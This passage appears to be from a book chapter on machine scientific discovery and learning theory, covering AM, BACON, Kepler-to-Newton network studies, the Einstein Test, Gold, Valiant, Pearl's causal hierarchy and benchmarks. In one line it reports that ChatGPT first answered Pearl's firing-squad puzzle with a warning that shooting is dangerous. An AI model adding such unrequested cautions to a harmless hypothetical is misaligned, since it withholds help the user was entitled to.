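| 2 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29, 31, 37, 41, 43, 47 |
| 3 | 4, 9, 25, 49 |

The second row contains the primes, and the third contains only squares of primes. AM then conjectured that every number breaks up into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach had suggested in 1742. It also examined numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat did not know at the time that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied these. AM based its conjectures only on examples and proved none of them.

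In 1984 two British computer scientists, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, found that parts of Lenat's account contradicted each other. The general description had a few broad heuristics working in a simple, uniform way, but the detailed listings contained special procedures for particular steps. A striking example was the procedure that replaced every item with one symbol, which looked as if Lenat had written it to get the program to numbers. Ritchie and Hanna also complained that the published account was too vague for anyone to rebuild the program or see which part had produced which result.

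Lenat replied the same year with John Seely Brown of Xerox. They said the discrepancies arose largely because Lenat had condensed long pieces of code into short English rules. They also gave a new explanation of why AM had worked. AM stored its definitions as short programs in Lisp, John McCarthy's programming language, whose basic operations are close to those of mathematics. A small change to a short Lisp definition therefore often produces another meaningful one. For example, deleting a single condition turns "equal" into "same length". As AM moved further into number theory, its definitions became longer, small changes seldom produced anything worthwhile, and the discoveries stopped.

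This explanation is good because it accounts for AM's failures as well as its successes. It also weakens some of Lenat's claims, since it attributes much of AM's success to the language instead of the heuristics. It does not answer the complaint that outsiders could not check the work, and Lenat's names for the results made that problem worse. A reader who sees the word "primes" thinks of everything mathematicians know about them, but AM had only a short definition, some examples and a score.

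### BACON and the planets

BACON looked for laws in tables of measurements. Pat Langley began it at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1970s and developed it with Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow. It had three core heuristics. If a quantity stayed constant, BACON reported a law. If two quantities rose together, it considered their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it considered their product.

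These are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. The table gives D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

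1. D and P rise together, so the program tries their ratio, D/P.
2. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P.
3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these and gets D³/P².
4. D³/P² stays constant to within about a tenth of a per cent, so the program reports it as a law.

A later version could add a quantity that nobody had measured. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three wires carry currents of 2, 3 and 5 with one battery, and 4, 6 and 10 with another. The program gives each wire a number equal to its current with the first battery. It then finds that dividing each wire's current with the second battery by that number always gives 2. A physicist would recognise the wire's number as its conductance, the inverse of its resistance, and the result as a form of Ohm's law.

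### Who chose the columns?

The obvious objection is that somebody had already put D and P in the table and left out everything else about the planets, such as their brightness or number of moons. With ten columns, the program would have 45 pairs to compare at the first step, and most of them would not lead to a law.

The distance D was also hard to obtain. Astronomers before Kepler could observe the direction of a planet in the sky but not its distance. To calculate the distances, Kepler had to assume, with Copernicus, that the planets go round the Sun and that the Earth is one of them. An astronomer who put the Earth at the centre would not have given it a row in the table. The table therefore depended on Copernicus's theory, which BACON did not have to discover.

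Langley and his colleagues also used tidy data in their first demonstration. Their imaginary planets had distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which fit the law exactly. Another test used measurements of Jupiter's moons by the seventeenth-century astronomer Giovanni Borelli. In these, D³/P² varies between about 51 and 58, so somebody has to tell the program how much variation to ignore.

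The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi generalised the objection. In Liu's (1996) summary, he held that the critical part of creativity is finding a problem rather than solving one, and that the problem, method and solution are all unknown at the start. He also thought that recognising a solution and proving it to others are the hardest parts. On this view, BACON would have to start with something like a falling apple and arrive at the question of gravity.

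One of Simon's replies was that we don't demand all this of people. In October 1900 the physicist Max Planck heard from a colleague about new measurements of heat radiation, and by that evening he had a formula that fitted them. He gets credit for the formula even though somebody else made the measurements.

In another reply, a 1990 experiment, Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary data without saying what the numbers stood for. Four of them found Kepler's law, using methods rather like BACON's. This is good evidence that finding the pattern needs no special genius. But it supports the critics' view equally well, because if people can find the law in a single session without knowing that the data describe planets, most of Kepler's achievement must lie in the work done before the table existed.

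Planck is another example that supports both sides. He is famous mostly for his work over the next two months, when he tried to explain why the formula held and found that he had to treat energy as coming in separate amounts.

Simon's most ambitious reply was that finding a problem is itself a kind of problem solving, so a program could do it. He and his colleagues had argued that the Logic Theorist already chose problems in a small way when it set itself intermediate goals. Liu rightly answers that this is not what Csikszentmihalyi meant, since a person had supplied the main goal. In 1988, however, Simon and Deepak Kulkarni described KEKADA, a program that proposed experiments and compared each result with its expectations. If the difference was large, it became the program's next problem. They modelled KEKADA on the biochemist Hans Krebs, who found in the early 1930s that a little of the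 amino acid ornithine made liver tissue produce far more urea than he expected. The programmers supplied the biochemistry behind KEKADA's expectations, but the program chose what to investigate.

Gary Livingston's program HAMB, from 2001, produced more than 8,000 plausible conjectures from records of attempts to grow protein crystals. That was more than the expert working with him was willing to read. HAMB then used general rules about what makes a finding interesting, such as favoring exceptions, to select 219 of them. The expert judged about three-quarters of those interesting. This is a useful result, though nobody knows how many good conjectures the program discarded.

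### Orbits without gravity

Kepler's law describes the planets, but it doesn't say why D³/P² is constant, or why the constant is different for Jupiter's moons. Newton's law of gravitation explains both. For a circular orbit, the pull of the Sun produces an acceleration of GM/D², where M is the Sun's mass and G is a fixed number. Moving in a circle of radius D with period P takes an acceleration of 4π²D/P². Setting these equal gives

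D³/P² = GM / 4π².

The constant therefore depends only on the mass of the central body. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the constant for its moons is about a thousandth of the constant for the planets. BACON could have found each constant separately, but it would have had nothing in its tables to connect them.

Modern neural networks raise the question again, because they can predict extremely well without anyone giving them D and P. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems until it could predict each planet's next position almost perfectly, even in systems that were not in its training data. They then asked whether it had learned anything like Newton's law.

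Their test relies on the fact that scientists who know a law can draw the right conclusions from very little new information. They trained the network further on some examples of the force on a planet, then had it estimate the force in other cases. A separate program then searched for the formula that best matched its estimates. In five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all nonsense. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, and did not involve distance. When they repeated the exercise with a simple model that received the true masses and positions, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

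They found something similar with Othello. When networks that had learned to produce legal moves had to reconstruct the board, they often got some squares wrong, but the mistaken board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This qualifies the 2023 experiment that recovered the board from a network's internal activity, because a network may contain information about the board without relying on it when it learns a new task.

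A network can therefore predict orbits well without having learned Newton's law. Kepler also predicted orbits without it, which makes the network's failure less surprising. The failure does not show that networks are unable to learn such laws.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the way coordinates were represented. The network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels, and at the start of training neighbouring labels were no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, its internal map of space was too poor to represent distances accurately, so it could not find a law that depends on distance. When the researchers supplied ordinary numbers instead, and added a little random error during training so that small mistakes would not build up, the predictions improved.

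What the new networks learned depended on how much of the past they could use. With the last 100 positions, a network's internal activity matched the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly, and matched the force less well. With only the last two positions, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough if the network can work out the acceleration, because over a short time *t*

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × *t*².

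With 100 positions, it can fit a curve to the past and continue it, without any need for a force.

The old objection to BACON also applies to this elegant result. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it. They can answer that "the next moment depends only on the recent past" is a very general assumption, much weaker than a law of gravity. A more awkward finding is that the networks with the long memory made better predictions, so anyone choosing a network for its accuracy would have picked one that had learned Kepler's ellipses over one that had learned Newton's forces.

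### Choosing experiments

BACON and the orbit networks worked with data that people had prepared. A scientist also has to decide which experiment to do next, and by 2026 language models were doing this well, at least in AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested them on eight open-ended problems, such as choosing the data on which to train a language model. The model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same second model always wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem.

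Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor. If the best expert took 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model took 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. An experiment's score can vary slightly between runs. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Feedback may also have inflated the models' results, because they could have each attempt scored by a known rule. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the rule in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by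 about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

They also had a language model sort 540 of the models' final entries by originality. It classed none as containing an invented component, meaning one with no precedent in the literature. The human entries, most of which combined known methods, contained none either, so the lack of invention here is no evidence that machines differ from experts.

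People had framed all eight problems. *TastyBench* distinguishes "tactical" taste, which covers designing experiments and reading their results, from "strategic" taste, which covers choosing a good problem and noticing when an anomaly deserves attention. There is less evidence about machines' strategic taste, and it is less favourable. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had experienced researchers compare 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that one researcher agrees with the others' preference 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few pairs. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to a discovery, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right.

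### A library that ends in 1911

One way round this difficulty is to use old problems, because we know which of them turned out to matter. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes this "Einstein Test" as a way of assessing whether a machine has the full range of human mental abilities.

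The proposal exists in several versions. The Chinese technology writer 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, attributes one to Hassabis, in which an AI whose training data stops at 1901 has to produce Einstein's papers of 1905, including special relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the machine a selection of what people knew before a breakthrough and asking it to solve the problems that led to the breakthrough.

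The date greatly affects what the test measures. By 1911 Einstein had already framed much of the problem. In 1907 he had realised that a person falling freely does not feel their own weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are in some deep way the same. In 1911 he used this to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount. He had not yet thought of describing gravity as the curvature of space and time, and he had no equations for it. A machine with a library from 1911 would still have to come up with that idea and its equations, but it could learn from its reading which question to ask. With a library from 1901, it would have to find the question as well. In the version by Benrimoh and colleagues, the examiners would supply the question.

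Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, predicts that language models will fail. Zahavy argues that they can find general rules in large amounts of data and deduce theorems from axioms, but that general relativity came from neither process. Einstein had too few observations to generalise from, and deduction could not supply the axioms it starts from. Zahavy thinks a language model could do the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but is "structurally incapable" of the leap to them. This account of the difficulty is convincing, but the history does not establish incapacity, since Einstein's way of reaching his axioms may not be the only way. The Unique Games proof later that year, with its unfamiliar code, also makes it harder to say in advance which inventions are beyond a language model, although inventing a mathematical tool differs from guessing how nature works.

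*Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a small attempt at such a test, in which the researcher Michael Hla trained a model on about 22 billion words and parts of words from before 1900. Given the results of experiments with light, the model wrote at one point that light must consist of separate pieces, roughly what Einstein proposed in 1905. It also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

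We can't conclude much from either answer. Developers trained LLaMa-3.1 on about 700 times as much text as Hla's model, so a failure by Hla's model may show only that its training text was too small. A success is hard to judge because a reader who knows modern physics can pick the sentence about light out of pages of nonsense, much as Lenat could see the primes among AM's concepts, but a reader in 1900 would have had no reason to prefer that sentence to the ones about steam engines.

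A machine's answer should count as a discovery only if the machine itself selected it. A library from 1911 would contain evidence it could use to do so, because astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the figure from his new theory, found that it agreed, and became confident in the theory. A machine could do the same calculation for each of its own theories before showing any of them to the examiners.

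## What can be learned from data: Gold, Valiant and Pearl

If a machine with a library that ended in 1911 failed to discover general relativity, we would want to know whether the machine was not capable enough or the library lacked the necessary information. We can sometimes answer such questions with mathematics. If two different worlds would produce exactly the same data, no learner can tell from the data which world it is in, no matter how clever it is or how long it works.

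From the 1960s on, a few theorists used mathematics to work out what a machine can learn. E. Mark Gold asked in 1967 whether a learner could identify a language from its sentences alone. In 1984 Leslie Valiant asked how many examples, and how much computing, a learner needs to find a rule that is nearly right. Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that the machine learning of the time could not answer questions about cause and effect. Each of these results depends on assumptions about the data and about what counts as success. Some of those assumptions do not hold for present-day systems, so the results do not by themselves show what machines will never do.

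### Learning a language from its sentences

Children hear many correct sentences, but they may get little reliable information about which strings of words are not sentences. According to a survey by Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, Gold was partly motivated by the question of how children learn to speak, though he wanted a precise theory.

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains Gold's model, in which a language is a set of strings. The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from the language, in any order and possibly with repeats, but every sentence appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It learns the language *in the limit* if from some point on it always gives the same, correct answer. Like the program Reviser, the learner need not know that it has reached that point. To learn a class of languages, it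 must succeed with every language in the class, whatever the order of the sentences.

Suppose the only symbol is "a", so that the possible sentences are "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. If the learner knows that the language is finite, it can guess that the language consists of exactly the sentences it has heard so far. Once it has heard every sentence in the language, its guess is correct and no longer changes.

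If we add one infinite language, which contains every string of a's, no learner can learn the larger class. A teacher can make any learner fail as follows.

1. The teacher repeats "a" until the learner guesses the language that contains only "a".
2. The teacher then adds "aa" and repeats both sentences until the learner guesses the language that contains just those two.
3. The teacher adds "aaa", and continues in the same way.

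If the learner ever fails to make the guess the teacher is waiting for, the teacher repeats the same few sentences forever, and the learner fails to learn a finite language. If the learner always makes the guess, it keeps changing its mind forever while the teacher presents every string of a's, so it fails to learn the infinite language.

The proof holds even for learners with unlimited memory and time. Johnson shows that several well-known writers misread it. The neuroscientist Terrence Deacon thought it depended on how complicated grammar is, and Jeffrey Elman and colleagues wrote as though relative clauses could make a single language unlearnable. A single language is trivially learnable in Gold's sense, by a learner that always guesses it. The difficulty comes from how the languages in a set overlap. Even an infinite set of languages is easy to learn if no two share a sentence, since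 one sentence then identifies the language.

### Ways round Gold's theorem

A learner that hears only correct sentences can never discover that its guess is too large. If it guesses that the language contains every string of a's when it really contains only three of them, nothing it hears will conflict with the guess. A teacher who also pointed out strings that are not sentences would remove this difficulty. The learner could then list the possible languages and always guess the first one that fitted what it had been told. This would work because every wrong guess would eventually conflict with something it was told.

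Another way to make learning possible is to restrict the class of possible languages. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes can be learned from correct sentences alone. Roughly, each language in the class must have a finite set of "telltale" sentences such that no other language in the class both contains them all and is a subset of that language. The infinite language of a's has no such set, because any finite set of its sentences is itself one of the finite languages.

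Many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem as support for the view that children are born knowing something about which languages are possible, but it supports that view less strongly than they hoped. Gold required the learner to identify the language exactly and to cope with the least helpful order of sentences, and real children may do neither.

Language models sharpen the puzzle because they write grammatical English after training mainly on text. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) credits Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan with an elegant solution, published in 2024, in which a model only has to produce new sentences that belong to the language, without identifying it. They proved that a learner can eventually do this for any class of infinite languages that can be put in a numbered list. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025)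 contrasts this result with the impossibility results of Gold and Angluin.

A small example shows why producing new examples of a language is easier than identifying it. Suppose a language consists of positive whole numbers, and contains either all of them or all but one. No learner can always identify the language, because a number that has not appeared yet may be missing or may still appear. But a learner can always name a number that it has not seen and that is larger than the count of examples so far. If the missing number is 7, the learner makes no mistakes from the seventh example onwards, because it only names numbers larger than 7, even though it never finds out whether a number is missing or which one.

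Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method succeeds, but it draws its sentences from a thinner and thinner part of the language. Later researchers asked for more variety, and *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds the requirement that the learner produce it in good time. Under that requirement, a learner can make "hallucinations" (strings outside the language) rare but cannot avoid them altogether. The result shows that a demand for variety can force mistakes on a learner that could otherwise have avoided them. It does not show that chatbots must tell untruths, because hallucinations in this sense are not false statements.

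### Probably and approximately

Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, teaches Gold's definition as preparation for Valiant's because the limitations of Gold's help to explain Valiant's choices. Gold let the teacher present examples in the worst possible order, required an exact answer and set no deadline. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, assumed instead that examples come from nature with fixed frequencies unknown to the learner. The learner may be slightly wrong and may occasionally fail altogether, but it has to finish in a reasonable number of steps.

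Valiant defined learning as acquiring a program by any means other than explicit programming. He was especially interested in things people can do without being able to say how, such as recognising a table. Dreyfus had also stressed that people cannot explain such skills, but Valiant saw this as the reason machines would have to learn them.

Valiant explained his idea of success with an urn of marbles. Suppose it holds ten types in unknown proportions, and we want a sample whose types account for at least 99 per cent of the marbles. Valiant proved that for S types and a tolerance of one part in h, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough. With S = 10 and h = 100, this gives 2 × 100 × (10 + 4.6), or about 2,900 draws. We may still miss several rare types, but there is a more than 99 per cent chance that they make up less than 1 per cent of the urn.

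Rules can be learned in much the same way. Valiant imagined a robot that teaches other robots to recognise elephants by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. Suppose the robots can observe ten yes-or-no features, such as whether an animal has a trunk, tusks or feathers. Suppose also that the right rule is a *conjunction*, a list of conditions that must all hold. A pupil can start with all twenty possible conditions ("has tusks", "has no tusks" and so on) and cross out any that an elephant does not meet. The first elephant leaves ten conditions. If it had tusks and the next has none, the pupil crosses out "has tusks" as well. As long as the right rule is a conjunction, this pupil never calls anything else an elephant, though it may fail to recognise an unusual one.

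Researchers later named this kind of learning *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, and derived a simple bound on the number of examples. It applies to any learner that picks a rule that fits every example from a finite set of rules, H, assuming H contains the right rule. Here the examples include other animals as well as elephants, each correctly labelled.

1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. Each example has at most a 1 − ε chance of agreeing with a bad rule.
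2. The chance that m independent examples all agree with it is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm).
3. There are |H| rules at most, so the chance that any bad rule survives is no more than |H| × e^(−εm).
4. To keep this chance down to δ, we need m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With ten features there are 3^10, or 59,049, conjunctions, because each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored. For a rule that is wrong in at most 10 per cent of cases, with 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The bound is 10 × (10.99 + 3.00) = 139.8, so 140 examples are enough. The bound grows with the logarithm of |H|, so doubling the number of rules adds seven examples.

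### Why a learner needs a bias

If the pupil considers every possible rule instead of only conjunctions, it has 2^1024 rules to choose from, because ten features can describe 1,024 different animals and a rule may classify each one as an elephant or not. The bound rises to 7,128 examples, about seven times the number of different animals, because the pupil can no longer generalise. For any animal it has not seen, exactly half of the rules that fit the examples classify it as an elephant.

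A learner therefore has to favour some rules before it sees any data, and this preference is called its *inductive bias*. The pupil that considers only conjunctions gets its bias from whoever set that restriction. A neural network's bias comes from its design and training method, and is much harder to describe. Dreyfus feared that networks would not generalise as people do, which in these terms means that their bias might differ from ours.

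The PAC guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. In the tank story, it would not cover pictures taken on a different kind of day. Valiant accepted this limitation and concluded from it that people who learned a concept from natural cases need to agree only about natural cases, so arguments about unnatural ones "may be meaningless activities". If he is right, our disagreement over whether the man with the Chinese rule book understands Chinese may only show that none of us learned the word "understand" from cases like his. Searle could reply that scientists often have good reason to extend a concept to cases that nobody had in mind when they learned it.

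### Rules that are too hard to find

Valiant's negative result comes from cryptography. Someone with the key to a good cipher can easily turn a message into code, but an outsider cannot work out how, even after seeing the code for many messages he chose himself. So if good ciphers exist, some rules are easy to follow but practically impossible to learn. Turing's small, unpredictable program on the Manchester computer was an informal example.

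The outsider has enough data but too little time. There are 2^1000 possible keys of 1,000 binary digits, and by the bound above about 7,000 examples would be enough to pick out a key that works nine times in ten. But nobody knows a fast way to find a key that fits the examples. The limit rests on the assumption that no fast way exists, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

A teacher can overcome this limit by dividing a hard concept into easier ones. Valiant thought that if learnable concepts are as limited as his results suggest, a good teacher would have to identify, name and order the intermediate concepts "in the manner of a programmer". Turing had called this kind of planned teaching cheating, but if Valiant was right, there may be no other way to teach some skills.

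### Seeing, doing and imagining

A shop can learn from its sales records how many people who buy toothpaste also buy floss. It may not be able to learn from them what would happen if it doubled the price of toothpaste. The price may have risen in the past because toothpaste was scarce everywhere, so customers could not find it cheaper next door. If the shop alone raises its price, customers may be able to buy toothpaste for less elsewhere, so the conditions differ from those that produced the records.

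In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels and argues that we cannot answer questions at a higher level with data from a lower one.

| Level | Typical question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | What does X tell me about Y? | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? |
| Intervention (doing) | What happens to Y if I do X? | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? |
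| Counterfactuals (imagining) | What would Y have been if X had been different? | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

Two lamps, X and Y, are enough to show the barrier between seeing and doing. The lamps are always both on (1) or both off (0).

| How the lamps work | What we see | What happens if we set X to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin decides X, and X causes Y | Both 1 half the time, both 0 half the time | Y is always 1 |
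| A hidden fair coin decides both X and Y | Both 1 half the time, both 0 half the time | Y is 1 half the time |

Both cases would produce the same records, so a million observations would not separate them, but a few experiments would. If we set X to 1 ten times and Y is on every time, the hidden coin is a poor explanation, since it would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that result.

Experiments have limits too. Suppose that in a large trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. The trial would give the same result either way, but a woman who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and not in the second.

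Pearl held that we can sometimes learn about causes without an experiment if we have a *causal model*, which states what affects what. The following invented figures for 1,000 patients give an example.

| Illness | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 (58%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

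If doctors gave the drug mainly to people who were already severely ill, we should compare mild cases with mild cases and severe with severe. Half the patients are mild cases and half severe, so giving everyone the drug would cure (90 + 50)/2 = 70 per cent, while giving it to nobody would cure (80 + 30)/2 = 55 per cent, which means the drug helps. But if doctors chose at random who got the drug, and the drug itself made the illness severe, then the bottom row gives the right comparison, 58 per cent against 70, and the drug does harm. The figures are the same in both situations, so we need to know something else, such as when the doctors measured severity.

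The limit Pearl described therefore applies to a learner that has only passive observations and no causal assumptions. He thought nearly all machine learning in 2018, including deep learning, fit this description, and that better curve-fitting would not overcome the limit.

### The mini-Turing test

In *The Book of Why*, published the same year, Pearl and Mackenzie propose a smaller version of Turing's game. Someone gives a machine a simple story, in any convenient form, and asks it causal questions that a person could answer. In their main example, a court orders an execution, a captain signals, and two soldiers, A and B, fire. The soldiers fire only on the signal, and one shot is enough to kill the prisoner.

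| Question | Level | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A fired. Did B? | Seeing | Yes, because A fires only when the captain signals, and then B fires too |
| A decides to fire without a signal. Does B fire? | Doing | No, because nothing has prompted B |
| The prisoner is dead. Would he be alive if A had refused to fire? | Imagining | No, because B's shot would have killed him |

A program can answer all of these questions from a diagram with arrows from the court to the captain, from the captain to each soldier, and from each soldier to the prisoner. For the second question, it deletes the arrow from the captain to A, sets A to "fires", and leaves everything else unchanged. For the third, it first infers from the death that the captain must have signalled. It keeps that fact, deletes the same arrow, and sets A to "does not fire". Records from real executions would not help with either question, because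 in every record both soldiers fired or neither did, as with the lamps.

Pearl and Mackenzie consider the objection that a machine could cheat with a stored list of answers. They attribute it to Searle's Chinese room, but it is closer to the table that Shannon, McCarthy and Block described, since Searle's man follows rules. Pearl and Mackenzie reply that such cheating is impossible, because a story with only ten yes-or-no variables allows about 30 million questions. But 30 million short answers would fit easily on a phone, so their reply is unconvincing for small stories, though it would be right for stories with a hundred variables. Small stories that are new to the machine are a better safeguard, because nobody can have stored the answers.

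### When the data are text

Pearl changed his mind about part of this after trying ChatGPT. He told his co-author in an interview, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), that he had not considered that text might itself contain causal information, and that the restrictions between levels "do not hold anymore" for a system trained on text. When he asked about the firing squad, the chatbot's first response was a warning that shooting people is dangerous. After some prompting, it gave an answer that he marked A+.

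A learner that sees only the lamps can never tell how they work. But if it also reads, "We switched X on by hand, and half the time Y stayed off," it can rule out the idea that X causes Y. It is still a passive observer, but it is observing a report of an experiment. *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum post about the interview, argues more generally that people write down what they knew, what they did and what happened next, so a model that learns to predict their writing can learn about actions. This doesn't contradict Pearl's mathematical result, which was about learners without such information.

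Pearl still thought in 2023 that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He expected that someone who moved from the firing squad example to one about inoculations, with the same causal structure, would have to prompt it again. An experiment from that year supports his view. Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave 17 language models lists of correlations and asked which causal claims followed. The models did little better than chance. Extra training helped, but the improvement largely disappeared when the researchers changed the variable names or the wording.

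Later models did better on other tests. In 2025 Hanna Dettki and colleagues compared four models with people on problems in which two causes can produce one effect. GPT-3.5's answers were often nonsensical, but GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini often followed the rules of probability more closely than people did. In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Vervoort and Nikolaev used puzzles that philosophers still argue about. In a typical one, a neuron A makes E fire and also blocks B, which would otherwise have made E fire. A is the cause, even though E would have fired without it. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini correctly identified causes in disputed cases like this. The result is impressive, though the chatbots may have been trained on discussions of similar diagrams, which philosophers have published for decades.

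The strongest evidence comes from systems that act. The language models that chose experiments in AI research in 2026 were working at Pearl's second level, since an experiment is an intervention. Pearl acknowledged in 2023 that training by trial and error takes a machine to "level one and three-fourths", because it learns from its own interventions. He added that a chess program trained this way can infer nothing about a move it has not tried. This claim is too strong, since programs like AlphaZero constantly evaluate moves in positions they have never encountered, using what they learned from other positions.

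In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that any agent that keeps making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. This suggests that Pearl was right that machines need causal models, but that people don't have to build them in by hand.

Some philosophers doubt that a language model grasps causes even when it answers correctly. Tiehen argues in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test* that the word "cause" appears in a model's training text just as the word "red" does. A model could therefore learn which answers people give to causal questions and pass the test without imagining anything. Tiehen calls this a "mini-Lovelace" objection, because the machine would depend entirely on people who can act and imagine and have written about doing so. In a 2026 article, *LLMs Lack a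 Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen goes further and claims that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations at all.

The objection works against a model that only repeats familiar answers about firing squads. It is much weaker against a model that correctly answers questions about a story nobody has told before, because the right answers depend on how the parts of the story are connected, and the model has to represent those connections somehow. It is weaker still against a model that designs an experiment and learns something its readers did not know.

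### What they took from Turing

All of this work resembles Turing's, but only some of it shows his influence. Gold used Turing's 1936 mathematics, since each guess in Gold's model names a Turing machine that recognises or generates the language. It is an open question whether he also had Turing's 1950 child machine in mind. Many people in the 1960s were asking how children learn to speak, so Gold's interest in children is weak evidence that he did.

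None of the nine references in Valiant's paper is to Turing. Valiant begins by noting that computability theory became possible once people had precise models of mechanical calculation, and he proposes to model learning just as precisely. Turing had supplied one of those models of calculation, so Valiant was following the example of Turing's mathematical work. Both men also contrasted learning with explicit programming, but nothing in the paper suggests that Valiant got the contrast from Turing.

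The connection to Turing is clearest in Pearl's case, although his 2018 paper does not cite Turing either. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie name their test after Turing and also credit him with the idea of classifying a thinking system by the questions it can answer. This lets them avoid a long argument about what causality is, much as Turing avoided one about what thinking is. The mathematics of the three levels does not come from Turing.

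They also take up Turing's proposal to build a child's mind and teach it, but reject his comparison of a child's brain to a new notebook. They think the brain is full of mechanisms and ready-made templates, including one for causes, which gives it a strong inductive bias. Language models start closer to Turing's notebook, with billions of numbers set at random. They have learned a great deal about causes, but they need thousands of times as much language as a child hears.

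## Benchmarks as successors to the imitation game

Pearl and Mackenzie narrowed Turing's game to questions about causes. Other researchers wanted to drop imitation as the test, and they now compare systems mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On two of the hardest benchmarks, the best systems' scores rose from near zero to nearly full marks in 18 months or less. People disagree about what such scores mean, as they did about conversation, because a machine might do well at a task without having the ability that the task is meant to reveal.

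### A bad experiment and a bad goal

The best-known attack on imitation is *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), in which Hayes and Ford complained that Turing's game is an experiment designed to detect nothing. A machine passes if the judge finds no difference between it and a person, but a better judge might have found one, and it is unclear when to stop looking. For example, sociolinguists had reported that American women use more colour words than men and are more likely to distinguish crimson from scarlet. In the version of the game with a man and a woman, a good judge would listen for this, so a good player would have to know it too. Every new finding about language would therefore make the game harder.

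They also objected that the game gives no credit for partial success. That is less true now than in 1995, since the San Diego experiments ranked ELIZA and several language models by how often judges took them for people. Such a ranking, however, depends on the judges as well as the machines.

They thought that imitation was a goal that rewarded the wrong skills, and said that a program built to win at it would be "an artificial con artist". One program that won the Loebner Prize sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges in the contest mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

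Hayes and Ford compared AI to flight. People spent centuries trying to build machines that flew like birds, but the Wright brothers succeeded by treating lift, power and control as separate problems. The comparison is good except that anyone could see whether the Wrights' machine was in the air, while people cannot agree on what counts as thinking, which is why Turing wanted a substitute for the question "Can machines think?"

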